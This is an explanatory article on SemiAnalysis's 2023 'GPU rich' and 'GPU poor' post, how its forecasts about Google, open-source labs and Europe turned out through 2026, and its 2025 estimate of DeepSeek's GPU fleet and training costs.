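# SemiAnalysis on the "GPU rich" and "GPU poor", and its reassessment after DeepSeek

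## What did SemiAnalysis claim in 2023, and how was it received?

In an August 2023 newsletter post, the research firm SemiAnalysis coined the terms "GPU rich" and "GPU poor" for AI developers with and without large stocks of the chips that train AI models. The post also forecast that Google would soon train its models with far more computing power than OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The distinction came up again in January 2025, when the Chinese lab DeepSeek seemed to have built a leading model on a small budget. SemiAnalysis responded that DeepSeek had far more hardware than most people assumed.

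### Chips, FLOPs and pre-training

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many calculations in parallel, as training and running an AI model requires. Nvidia makes most GPUs, and in 2023 the most important ones for AI were the A100 and its faster successor, the H100. Google designs its own chip for the same work, the TPU (tensor processing unit). "Compute" means the computing power a developer has, or the amount used for one model. It is measured in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation.

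Language models learn mostly in pre-training, the first stage of training. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, and the training software corrects the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. In *The State of Silicon and the GPU Poors*, a November 2023 interview on the Latent Space podcast, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel gave the usual formula for the compute involved, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Doubling both the model's size and the amount of training text therefore quadruples the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) needed.

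*Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, 2023), the post that introduced the two terms, opens with an example of this multiplication. In early 2020 Google had a chatbot model, Meena. By Google's comparison, it had 1.7 times the capacity of OpenAI's GPT-2 and 8.5 times the training data, which multiplies to a little over 14 times the compute. Within months OpenAI released GPT-3, with more than 65 times the parameters and more than 60 times the tokens, and so roughly 4,000 times the compute. Patel and Nishball call the difference in performance "massive". They do not say whether the baseline is GPT-2 or Meena, but the parameter ratio fits Meena, which had 2.6 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion.

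Forecasters have since generalised the pattern. Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*, published about a year after GPT-4, projects future progress from the consistent improvement that came with each tenfold increase in "effective compute". This term means raw compute adjusted for better algorithms. If gains come with each factor of ten, an obvious jump requires a large multiple of compute.

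### How the firm counts chips

Patel has consulted on semiconductors since 2017. He told Latent Space that he started the newsletter out of boredom in November 2021 and began hiring the next year. SemiAnalysis now has more than 318,000 subscribers, but much of its business is with institutions, including hedge funds, the largest cloud companies and government agencies. It sells "industry models", which are running estimates of chip shipments, data-centre capacity and the cost of owning GPUs. It also sells a research service for stock-market investors, and consulting for people about to invest in chips or clouds.

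Google keeps its TPU numbers secret, and by Patel's account most people at its AI lab, DeepMind, do not know them either. SemiAnalysis estimates them by studying Google's suppliers. Its analysts ask which manufacturer builds the server boxes (Celestica), which company supplies chip design and networking (Broadcom), and how much high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging capacity is going into TPUs. A chip of a given design needs a fixed amount of memory and packaging, so the orders limit how many chips Google can be building. This method is good for learning how many chips a company will receive but much weaker for predicting what the company will do with them, and the 2023 forecast depended on both.

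The research behind the post was slow, but Patel wrote the text in four hours. He showed it to a few people, and one suggested an addition because it would "piss off" the open-source community. Patel included it, so some of the post's rudeness was deliberate.

### Two camps and a forecast

Patel and Nishball call access to compute "a bimodal distribution", meaning that most developers have either a lot or very little. The GPU rich are the handful of firms with 20,000 or more A100s or H100s, mainly OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, X and Meta. They expected these six to have the most compute per researcher, enough for one person to use hundreds or thousands of GPUs on a pet project. They also expected a few of the GPU-rich firms and several Chinese ones to pass 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2024. They also say that top researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area were boasting about GPU counts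 and choosing where to work partly on that basis. Meta expected to own the second-largest number of H100s in the world and used this in recruiting.

The 20,000-GPU threshold is rough. Patel and Nishball do not explain why they chose that number, though Patel estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, the leading model at the time, on the same number of A100s. They also count A100s and H100s equally, although an H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second and an A100 only 312 trillion. Patel told Latent Space that about 7,000 H100s running for three months might be enough to beat GPT-4, so a firm with far fewer than 20,000 GPUs could still train a model at the 2023 frontier.

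Patel and Nishball counted among the GPU poor "a whole host" of startups and open-source researchers, who publish their models for anyone to download. They also included three well-known companies: Hugging Face, which hosts open models; Databricks, a data-software company that had just bought the model builder MosaicML for $1.3 billion; and Together, which rents out computing power for open models. All three had thousands of H100s on the way, which Patel and Nishball thought too few to win much of the market. According to Latent Space's figures from that autumn, Together had 4,424 H100s in production and Hugging Face's training service offered at most 1,000 GPUs, while Meta was putting 100,000 online. Patel and Nishball called Europe's startups and government-backed supercomputers "completely uncompetitive".

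SemiAnalysis called Google the most compute-rich firm in the world. It said that Google, with its coming model Gemini, was on pace to exceed GPT-4's total pre-training FLOPs fivefold before the end of 2023 and had a clear path to 20 times by the end of 2024. Whether Google was willing to release such models without blunting them or hurting its existing business was, SemiAnalysis wrote, "a different discussion".

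Patel and Nishball most likely cut the figure from 100 to 20 within a day or so of publishing. Lifeboat Foundation's *Google Gemini Eats The World*, a repost of the opening passages, has 100 times instead of 20 in the same sentence. But Business Insider's *The tech world is being dividing into 'GPU rich' and 'GPU poor.'* (2023) was already quoting 20 on 28 August, the date on the post, and an older copy of SemiAnalysis' *Google Gemini Eats The World* also has 20. The free part of the post doesn't note a correction. The change reduced the implied rise during 2024 from twentyfold (5 to 100) to fourfold (5 to 20).

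Non-subscribers cannot check either number. The free text stops just after Patel and Nishball introduce a chart of the advanced chips that Google and OpenAI would add each quarter. The assumptions they describe favour OpenAI. Its GPUs quadruple over two years, while the chart counts only Google's new TPUv5 and leaves out its older TPUs, its GPUs and the smaller TPUv5e. Four days later, Patel and Kostovic (2023), in *TPUv5e*, called that smaller chip a "massive cost advantage" for many outside customers. The promised analysis of Gemini's training systems is behind the paywall, so many of those who publicly debated the forecast had not seen the evidence for it.

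### Quality, revenue and wasted effort

Patel and Nishball move freely between claims that need separate evidence. One is that compute predicts a model's quality. They support it with GPT-3, where the gap in compute was at least a factor of hundreds, which is little evidence of what a fivefold gap would do. Their account of Google also counts against the claim, because Google's chips did it no good until somebody decided to use them on a large model. They write that Google had "all the keys to the kingdom" in 2020 and fumbled. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer design behind modern language models, had predicted in an internal memo that such models would come to dominate the world's computing, but Google's decision-makers ignored the memo or laughed at it.

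Patel and Nishball also claim that compute predicts commercial success. Hugging Face, Databricks and Together hoped to train and adapt models for business customers. Patel and Nishball argue that Hugging Face and Together, with the few hundred million dollars they had raised, could not train even "N-1" models, one generation behind the best, and so would have no base model to adapt. Meanwhile Nvidia, which supplied almost all their chips, was selling a rival service, DGX Cloud, to many large companies. Patel and Nishball concede that outsiders did not know what those customers paid, and that some heavy buyers of compute (the startup Cohere, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates) were not making their money back. These concessions leave a weaker claim, that companies must spend heavily to compete but may not profit. Even that assumes a company must train its own base model, at a time when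 Meta was giving its Llama models away.

Patel and Nishball accuse the GPU poor of choosing work that wastes their time. This could be true even if compute mattered much less than Patel and Nishball think. They say that some researchers spent countless hours adapting models on GPUs with too little memory, while others compressed models until the quality suffered, or trained small models on the outputs of larger ones to climb public leaderboards that rewarded style over accuracy. They singled out Hugging Face's leaderboards for leading the open-source movement to build useless models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI #27*, was not sure about the charge against Hugging Face. A leaderboard with GPT-4 on top, Claude and GPT-3.5 some way behind and everything else far below did not look so broken to him, though he allowed that it might make open models look better than they were.

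### What the GPU poor should do instead

In the post, Patel and Nishball advised open-source developers to build mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. Most developers still built "dense" models, which use every parameter for each token, because Llama was dense. The post also recommended speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. It urged developers to assemble clean pre-training datasets of more than 10 trillion tokens and open data for teaching models to follow instructions, write better evaluations, and learn to serve many customised models from shared machines. Otherwise, Patel and Nishball wrote, open source had no way to compete with the commercial giants.

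The hardware side of this advice depends on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read a model's parameters. Patel gave Latent Space the example of Llama's 70-billion-parameter version, which takes up 70 gigabytes when compressed to one byte per parameter. A chip serving a single user must read all of it for every token, so generating 30 tokens a second, a comfortable reading speed, requires 2,100 gigabytes a second. An H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes a second. A phone can read about 50, so it would need more than a second for each token even if the model fitted into its memory. A mixture-of-experts model reads only some of its parameters for each token, and speculative decoding can produce several tokens from one reading. Both use more memory or more arithmetic to save bandwidth, which is worthwhile on a laptop or a phone.

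The advice about data suits a small budget less well. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens. Latent Space estimated that repeating the training run for the 70-billion-parameter version on Hugging Face's largest cluster would take about 43 days and cost about $2 million, before any work on the data. By the formula above, training on 10 trillion tokens would take five times as long, or about seven months, and cost about $10 million. Volunteers can assemble a dataset of that size, but training on it requires a large cluster.

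### "Are the numbers wrong?"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X on Monday 28 August. He wrote that Google had got "that semianalysis guy" to publish its "internal marketing/recruiting chart", as Business Insider's *AI bros are at war* (2023) reported the next day. Patel replied with a doctored picture of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, force-feeding Altman milk. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Rages at Report That Google's New AI Crushes GPT-4* quotes the accompanying text, which said the data came "from a supplier of Google" and "we made the chart". Elon Musk asked Altman, "Are the numbers wrong?" Altman did not answer, according to DailyAI's *Google's Gemini is expected to outperform GPT-4* (2023). Both Altman's post and Patel's reply were about the chart's origin, and Altman did not dispute any of its figures.

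The most common objection was that more compute does not necessarily make a better model. An X user called Teknium complained that the headline "Gemini Smashes GPT-4 by 5x" makes Gemini sound five times better, when the number refers to compute. A commenter on the forum Hacker News pointed to data and the training process, and wanted to see Gemini beat GPT-4 at actual tasks first. This is a fair criticism of the headline, but a little unfair to the article, where Patel and Nishball specify pre-training FLOPs. A Reddit user, neutral on whether Patel was right, called the claim "a bold and very falsifiable prediction".

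Other readers found the forecast modest. Mowshowitz responded to the projected fivefold and twentyfold increases with "that's it?", since he would have expected at least that much acceleration, especially from Google. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, repeated both projections in its September newsletter and thought they could mean a "meaningful spike" in capabilities. But it also put the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at 100-fold. On a logarithmic scale, a fivefold increase is about a third of that step and a twentyfold increase about two-thirds. Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Inflection, was promising models 100 times larger than the current frontier within 18 months, on hardware his company already owned.

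### A label people gave themselves

Much of AI Twitter resented the post, but the companies on the poor list took it with some humour. Hugging Face's technology chief called himself "unapologetically GPU-middle-class", according to Turing Post's *FOD#17*. Hugging Face had just raised $235 million from investors including Nvidia, at a valuation of $4.5 billion, which Patel and Nishball thought was too high for it to raise the money it needed for hardware. The joke is also a fair criticism of the post's bimodal split, which leaves almost no middle class even though a company with a few thousand H100s has far more computing power than a student with one gaming card. When Business Insider sorted the names, it also added an in-between group, for Cohere, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates.

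People soon applied the terms to themselves. Fal, a company that hosts AI models, handed out "GPU poor" and "GPU rich" hats at the AI Engineer Summit that autumn, and one of each lay on the table when Patel recorded his interview. Hugging Face's *Hardware* guide describes how members can list their chips on a public profile, and the site has labelled owners of modest machines GPU-poor. On 28 May 2024 one member, Ali Elfilali, announced that he was "officially considered #gpu_poor" but "#data_rich". By September 2024 Mobius Labs, which works on shrinking large models, said it aimed to bring them to "GPU-poor environments", and in June 2026 a Hugging Face member was using "gpu-poor" as an account name. In most of these cases the phrase means little more than owning modest hardware, without the original threshold of 20,000 GPUs or the accusation of wasted effort.

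By November 2023, Patel had loosened the term himself. He told Latent Space that OpenAI, which everybody considered rich, had far fewer FLOPs than Google, and that "everyone is GPU poor" because compute would always be a bottleneck. He now spoke of a "relative totem pole", a ranking with many levels instead of two camps. He still thought adapting small existing models was a waste of time unless they were to run on a phone or laptop. His hosts disagreed, and saw opportunities for small companies in both fine-tuning and better data. But Patel praised Together for Medusa, a form of speculative decoding that it had probably developed on one server with eight GPUs. He also praised Mistral, a Paris startup that had "trained a fricking awesome model on relatively fewer GPUs", although in August he and Nishball had called Europe's startups completely uncompetitive.

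## How have the 2023 forecasts turned out?

Google did overtake OpenAI with Gemini 3 in November 2025, but almost a year after the last date in the forecast, and its lead did not last long. SemiAnalysis's figures for Google's training compute were probably too high. Its predictions about the GPU poor were less accurate, mainly because companies such as Hugging Face found ways to grow without training large models.

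| Forecast, August 2023 | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Google exceeds GPT-4's pre-training compute fivefold by the end of 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra used an estimated 2.4 times as much | Probably wrong |
| Google has a clear path to 20 times by the end of 2024 | No known Google model; xAI's Grok-3 reached about 22 times in February 2025 | Unconfirmed for Google |
| A few GPU-rich firms pass 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2024 | Several were building single clusters of that size by June 2024 | Roughly right |
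| Hugging Face and Together get "left in the dust" | Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion; Together became a GPU cloud | Wrong for Hugging Face |
| Nvidia's own cloud service takes their customers | Nvidia reportedly scaled its cloud business back in about 2025 | Wrong |
| Europe's startups are uncompetitive and fall behind | Mistral reached GPT-4's scale in 2024; the top three labs in 2026 are American | Half right |

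### Five times GPT-4, then twenty

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks how much compute goes into AI models, estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, took 5.0 × 10²⁵. That is about 2.4 times as much, or half the ratio SemiAnalysis forecast. Epoch AI labels both estimates "low-precision". It based the GPT-4 figure on the hardware and the length of the training run, but for Ultra it combined hardware details with an estimate inferred from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested the benchmark method on models whose compute it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the Ultra figure is too low by that much, the true ratio is about five, so the forecast may still have been right.

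SemiAnalysis's later judgement makes this less likely. Patel and Nishball (2024) wrote in *100,000 H100 Clusters* that the compute behind Ultra was "of similar magnitude or even higher" than GPT-4's, and they grouped Ultra with models from Meta and Nvidia that used far less than five times GPT-4's compute. They would probably have described a fivefold lead differently.

Google announced Ultra in December 2023 with benchmark scores slightly above GPT-4's on most tests. Six months later Patel and Nishball considered every model on the market roughly GPT-4 level, and blamed an "inferior architecture" for Ultra's failure to do anything new. If Epoch's compute estimates are right, Google used more than twice as much compute as OpenAI to reach about the same level. The comparison is a little circular, since Epoch's figure for Ultra depends partly on how well Ultra scored, but it doesn't support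 the idea that a fivefold lead in compute would let Ultra "smash" GPT-4 in quality.

Twenty times GPT-4's compute would be about 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. The first model that Epoch AI puts above even 10²⁶ is Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI (the "X" on the list of GPU-rich firms) released in February 2025. Epoch estimates that Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, about 22 times as many as GPT-4. The forecast was therefore off by only two months, but it named the wrong company. Epoch has no figure for Google's flagship of that period, Gemini 2.0 Pro, so Google may have trained a larger model than outsiders know of. SemiAnalysis had also written only that the "path is clear" given Google's construction plans, and a company with enough chips for such a run can use them for something else.

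The forecast about hardware held up better. According to Patel and Nishball, OpenAI (with Microsoft), xAI and Meta were racing in June 2024 to build single clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs. By their figures, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about eleven weeks to perform the computation that went into Grok-3.

### From the best model to "zero"

In November 2025 SemiAnalysis had reason to feel vindicated. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) called Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the two best models in the world. Google had trained Gemini 3 entirely on its own TPUs, while OpenAI, by their account, had not completed a full-scale pre-training run for a widely deployed frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. But Anthropic had also used TPUs for Opus 4.5, so Google's hardware was helping a competitor as much as Google. Patel and colleagues treated this as good news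 for Google, because they expected Anthropic to buy 400,000 more TPUs and rent another 600,000 through Google Cloud.

Google's lead did not last. Sundar Pichai had announced its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June 2026, but by August it had still not come out. Google had delayed it by two months after internal tests showed it trailing rivals in areas such as coding, two people told Reuters (*Race to regain AI model supremacy*, The Business Times, 2026). In July Pichai conceded that Google had to improve at coding but denied that it was losing the race (Stanciuc, *Google is not losing the AI race*, 2026). On 5 August Google moved Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, into a chairman's role and put his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, in charge. Jeff Dean, who had started the TPU programme, left with three other senior engineers to found a company.

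Two days later, *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) said that DeepMind was "no longer a frontier lab" and that its odds of producing the best model again had "dropped to zero". It ranked Gemini eighth or ninth in the world. Patel was one of the four authors. "GCP" is Google's cloud business.

Kan and colleagues objected mainly to how Google allocated its compute. They estimated that Google would sell Anthropic outright more than 20% of all TPUs shipped from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027. This was on top of the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic already rented from Google, and many more that Anthropic and Meta had committed to rent. Meta and SpaceX, which by then owned Musk's AI lab, were also leasing out spare computing power, but they could take it back for their own researchers. Google's long contracts did not include that option.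 Google had a large financial incentive to supply other companies. Kan and colleagues put Gemini's annualised revenue at $12 billion, and projected that by the end of 2027 Google would be making about $120 billion from selling TPUs and another $73 billion from other companies' AI work on its cloud.

They also pointed to staff departures and company culture. Many of DeepMind's best reinforcement-learning researchers had left, as had Noam Shazeer, whose memo Google had ignored in 2020. Data in *What Hugging Face means for Nvidia* (Nusca, 2026) partly support this. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures had fallen sharply, and Anthropic was the most common destination, but DeepMind was still gaining more researchers and engineers than it lost. Kan and colleagues thought new managers could not fix a company that was "extremely bureaucratic, painfully slow, and strategically timid". As an example,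 they said DeepMind had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT but could not release it because Google feared for its main business.

These are good reasons to expect trouble, but they do not justify a probability of zero. Pichai told investors on 22 July, more than two weeks before Kan and colleagues published, that Google had begun its most ambitious pre-training run so far, for Gemini 4, and had concentrated a great deal of compute on it, according to ifanr's *给 Gemini 道歉，请自觉排队* (2026). Kan and colleagues dismissed the talk of Gemini 4 as hype. Since a large model takes many months to develop, a lab's current ranking mostly reflects decisions from the year before, and the lab can look weakest just before its next big model is ready.

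### Gemini 4

Google unveiled the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, on 30 September, less than eight weeks after the verdict. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported that only a small group of cybersecurity partners had access at first. Argon scored 53 on the "Intelligence Index", which the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). That was level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous model of that class.

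A second model, Carbon, followed on 28 October. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked it first with 59 points on a revised version of the index, nine more than Argon. Carbon led four of the nine component tests, covering reasoning, scientific tasks, factual knowledge and automation, but not coding or office work. Google again limited access to selected users. Anthropic and OpenAI both moved ahead again within three weeks. On 18 November Google released Neon to the public, and Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gave it 61 points, third behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Coding had been Google's acknowledged weakness in July, but in a separate test of coding agents Neon scored 59, against 58 for Anthropic's two strongest models, at about half the cost per task.

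Carbon took the lead within twelve weeks, an event the forecast had given zero probability. This counts against the forecast, even though the lead was brief, on a single index, and with a model most people could not use. Patel apologised personally after seeing Carbon's results. On 20 November SemiAnalysis posted a mock "apology form" to Hassabis, with reasons ticked such as not having read the model card, and the "is" crossed out in "Gemini is cooked". Hassabis accepted. Arthur Douillard, a DeepMind researcher, thanked the firm for the motivation. His team had printed the article and kept it on their desks, and he said that some of the problems had been real at the time, according to ifanr.

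### Chips that Google owns and chips that DeepMind can use

Douillard's remark suggests that SemiAnalysis's diagnosis was better than its forecast. SemiAnalysis had called Google the most compute-rich firm in the world in 2023, and Google's stock of TPUs had grown since, yet DeepMind's researchers were short of them. Google needed the same chips to train the next Gemini, answer current users' questions and serve Google Cloud's customers. ifanr reports that coding got too few resources during this period because compute was scarce and the project's leaders disagreed about priorities.

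The compute a company owns is therefore a poor measure of what its researchers can use. A TPU that Google has sold to Anthropic counts towards Google's production but contributes nothing to Gemini. A rented TPU is unavailable until the contract ends, and a chip being used to answer users' questions cannot run an experiment at the same time. How Google divides its chips among these uses cannot be determined from supply-chain orders, and Google does not publish a breakdown. The chart in the 2023 post included all of Google's new TPUv5 chips in the company's total, regardless of who ended up using them.

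In an interview published on 20 October 2026, Pichai said that DeepMind's frontier research has first claim on Google's computing capacity, even though this can limit cloud sales in the short term (EconoTimes, *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens*, 2026). He added that Google plans its infrastructure two to three years ahead. But Haranas's *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise* (2026) reports that Google Cloud already had a $514 billion order backlog in July. DeepMind's first claim presumably applies only to capacity that Google has not already promised to someone else, so both Pichai's statement and Kan and colleagues' figures could be correct.

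### The other GPU-rich firms

Anthropic gained most from Google's willingness to sell compute. The company was already on the GPU-rich list in 2023, but much of its later growth in compute came from Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. It now has the top-ranked model. Its success supports the claim that a leading lab needs a lot of compute, but not that the company with the most hardware will win.

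OpenAI has also relied on other companies' machines from the start. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023) reports that in 2023 OpenAI got its GPUs through Microsoft's Azure cloud, while Inflection used Azure and the cloud company CoreWeave. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta had also become TPU customers by November 2026.

Inflection is the clearest failure on the rich list. It had promised models 100 times larger than the frontier models of 2023, but according to Epoch AI, its largest known training runs, for Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5, each used about 10²⁵ FLOPs, half of GPT-4's compute. In March 2024 its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of the staff moved to Microsoft. Inflection, whose business could not pay for the thousands of GPUs it rented, gave up competing at the frontier.

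Meta and xAI had plenty of hardware. Meta trained Llama 3.1, its largest open model of 2024, with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, nearly twice GPT-4's total, and released it for free. xAI trained Grok-3 with about 13 times Epoch's estimate of the compute used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released the same month, but xAI did not gain a lasting lead. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis told clients that Meta and xAI would probably both pass Google in model quality by the end of the year. In mid-November only Anthropic and OpenAI ranked above Google. Meta and xAI remain close behind, and in October each had a model that beat Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of office work.

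### The GPU-poor firms

Hugging Face was valued at $4.5 billion in 2023, which Patel and Nishball thought too high. In 2025 the company turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia at a $7 billion valuation, reportedly because it did not want one dominant investor. *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it agreed in September 2026 to sell itself to Nvidia for $12.93 billion. By then it had 18 million users and 200,000 business clients, most of whom came for models that other people had trained.

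This forecast looks worse because the buyer is Nvidia, which Patel and Nishball had said was "eating their lunch" with DGX Cloud. Nvidia reportedly scaled back its cloud business about a year before the deal, and Nusca describes the purchase as a way back in. Hugging Face appeals to Nvidia partly because people who download open models need chips to run them, and usually choose Nvidia's. Compute still matters in this business, but Hugging Face did not have to own much of it. Once the sale is complete, Hugging Face will belong to the world's largest GPU maker, so only its record up to 2026 is a fair test of the forecast.

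Patel and Nishball gave Databricks a better chance than Hugging Face or Together, and thought it might catch up if it spent several times more on hardware. In March 2024 Databricks released DBRX, a mixture-of-experts model trained on 12 trillion tokens with 3,072 H100s. This approach was close to what SemiAnalysis had advised the GPU poor to do. DBRX uses 36 billion parameters for each token, so its training took about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, an eighth of GPT-4's total. Databricks reported that DBRX beat GPT-3.5, the generation before GPT-4. The achievement soon mattered less, because stronger base models were becoming free. By May 2024 SemiAnalysis expected Meta's largest Llama 3 model to give anyone who could rent an H100 server a model as capable as GPT-4.

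Together moved out of the "GPU poor" group, or at least changed businesses. By late 2025 Patel and colleagues listed it with CoreWeave and Lambda among the specialist cloud companies that Nvidia had invested in. Its business is now renting out GPUs, so its results can't show how well a lab does without them.

Mistral is the test case in Europe. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train and Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10²⁵, though both estimates are rough. The second figure matches GPT-4's compute, and Mistral Large 2 came out in July 2024, less than a year after the post. By Patel's arithmetic, a run of that size takes around 7,000 H100s for three months, so Mistral was no longer GPU-poor in any ordinary sense, though it may never have reached the 20,000 chips that SemiAnalysis set as the threshold for being GPU-rich. Mistral caught up with the 2023 frontier by getting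 far more compute, which fits SemiAnalysis's view of what competing requires but not its prediction that Europeans would choose to stay GPU-poor. The leading American labs had moved past that frontier by then, and no European company has caught up with them since.

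## How many GPUs did DeepSeek have, and how good are SemiAnalysis's estimates?

SemiAnalysis was right that DeepSeek had far more than the 2,048 GPUs it used to train its V3 model, and that it had spent far more than that run's advertised price of under $6 million. SemiAnalysis's figure of 50,000 advanced GPUs is much less certain. More than half of them were probably a slow version made for China, so the fleet had roughly the arithmetic power of 25,000 H100s. Nobody has published an independent count, and a leaked transcript from 2026 suggests that DeepSeek itself had less than half of that.

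### A run for $5.576 million

In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek put the cost of training the model at $5.576 million. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, of which 2.664 million went to pre-training, 119,000 to teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 to post-training. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The work would take about 57 days on 2,048 H800s running around the clock.

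The price drew wide attention only after 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons through a problem before answering. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, erasing nearly $600 billion of market value, according to Slashdot's *DeepSeek Has Spent Over $500 Million on Nvidia Chips*. Many people suspected DeepSeek of hiding its real costs.

Epoch AI found that implausible. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times 37 billion times 14.8 trillion gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs of training compute. Epoch AI assumed that an H800 can do at most 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision DeepSeek used, so the maximum for 2.664 million GPU-hours is about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek therefore needed only 23% of its chips' theoretical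 maximum, which is an unspectacular rate. Epoch AI thought the reported hours were, if anything, high for such a model. The general formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) give a similar figure of about 2.5 million GPU-hours, and the technology newsletter Stratechery also concluded that 2.8 million were enough.

Epoch AI and Stratechery accepted DeepSeek's figure for the amount of training text, while *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* assumed about 13.4 trillion tokens, based on a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Neither approach can confirm the real amount. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, but you can't tell from the model how many tokens it was trained on. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens as it reported, the run would have cost about $11 million, which is still very little for a model that competed with GPT-4o.

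The price covers only the final run. DeepSeek wrote that it excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data" (an ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to see how much that part matters). The price also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the GPUs.

DeepSeek did not at first disclose what it cost to turn V3 into R1. Epoch AI estimated about $1 million from the number of training steps and the length of the model's answers, but warned that it had guessed how many answers the model generated at each step. In SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote that the omission was "not an accident", because the true figure would show that DeepSeek had more GPUs than people thought. In September 2025 DeepSeek reported in the journal Nature that the training took 147,000 H800 hours, which would cost $294,000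 at the same rate of $2 an hour, on top of the cost of V3. Unless DeepSeek falsified that figure, Epoch AI's estimate was more than three times the actual cost, and the omission had not concealed a large training run.

### SemiAnalysis's estimate

On 31 January 2025, four days after Nvidia's shares crashed, Patel and colleagues estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek had "access to around 50,000 Hopper GPUs". Hopper is the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, the H800 and a later version for China, the H20. They estimated that about 10,000 of these were H800s and about 10,000 were H100s, and said that DeepSeek had ordered many more H20s. heise's *DeepSeek* lists the remaining 30,000 as H20s. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created DeepSeek in 2023, had also bought 10,000 of the older A100s in 2021, before the United States restricted their export.

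SemiAnalysis was "confident" that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs. It also estimated that DeepSeek's total capital spending on servers was about $1.6 billion and that operating the clusters cost $944 million. The $500 million is a minimum for the chips, while the $1.6 billion is a best guess for complete servers, which may explain the large gap between them. The $1.6 billion is about $27,000 for each of the 60,000 GPUs. At least one early summary of the post gives $1.3 billion, so SemiAnalysis may have revised the figure soon after publication, as it seems to have done with its forecast for Google in 2023.

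A hedge fund could plausibly have afforded this. According to the newsletter writer Linas, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put about $3 billion of his own money into the company in 2026.

### Converting the fleet to H100s

The three Hopper chips differ because Nvidia designed two of them to comply with successive American export rules. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with neighbouring GPUs more slowly. Epoch AI puts the rate at about 100 gigabytes a second when the chips combine their results, compared with 225 for the H100. The slower exchange matters in training because thousands of GPUs work on one model and must keep sharing their results.

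When Washington tightened the rules, Nvidia restored the full link speed in the H20 and cut the arithmetic speed instead. Nvidia rates the H20 at 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the H100 at 989 trillion, so an H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100.

| GPU | Number | Trillion operations per second | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 989 | 10,000 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 989 | 10,000 |
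| H20 | 30,000 | 148 | 4,500 |
| All Hoppers | 50,000 | | 24,500 |
| A100 | 10,000 | 312 | 3,150 |
| Whole fleet | 60,000 | | 27,650 |

The H20s are 60% of the Hoppers but supply less than a fifth of their arithmetic capacity. They are better suited to answering users, which depends more on memory bandwidth. An H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for an H100. Measured by bandwidth, the 50,000 Hoppers are equivalent to about 56,000 H100s. The right conversion therefore depends on how the chips are used, and for training a new model it is the lower one, based on arithmetic.

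### Why both prices can be right

Patel and colleagues called the $6 million headline "wrong" and compared it to quoting one item on a bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. They pointed out that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had to raise billions to run the company. The objection to the headlines is fair, but DeepSeek had stated the same limits in its own report.

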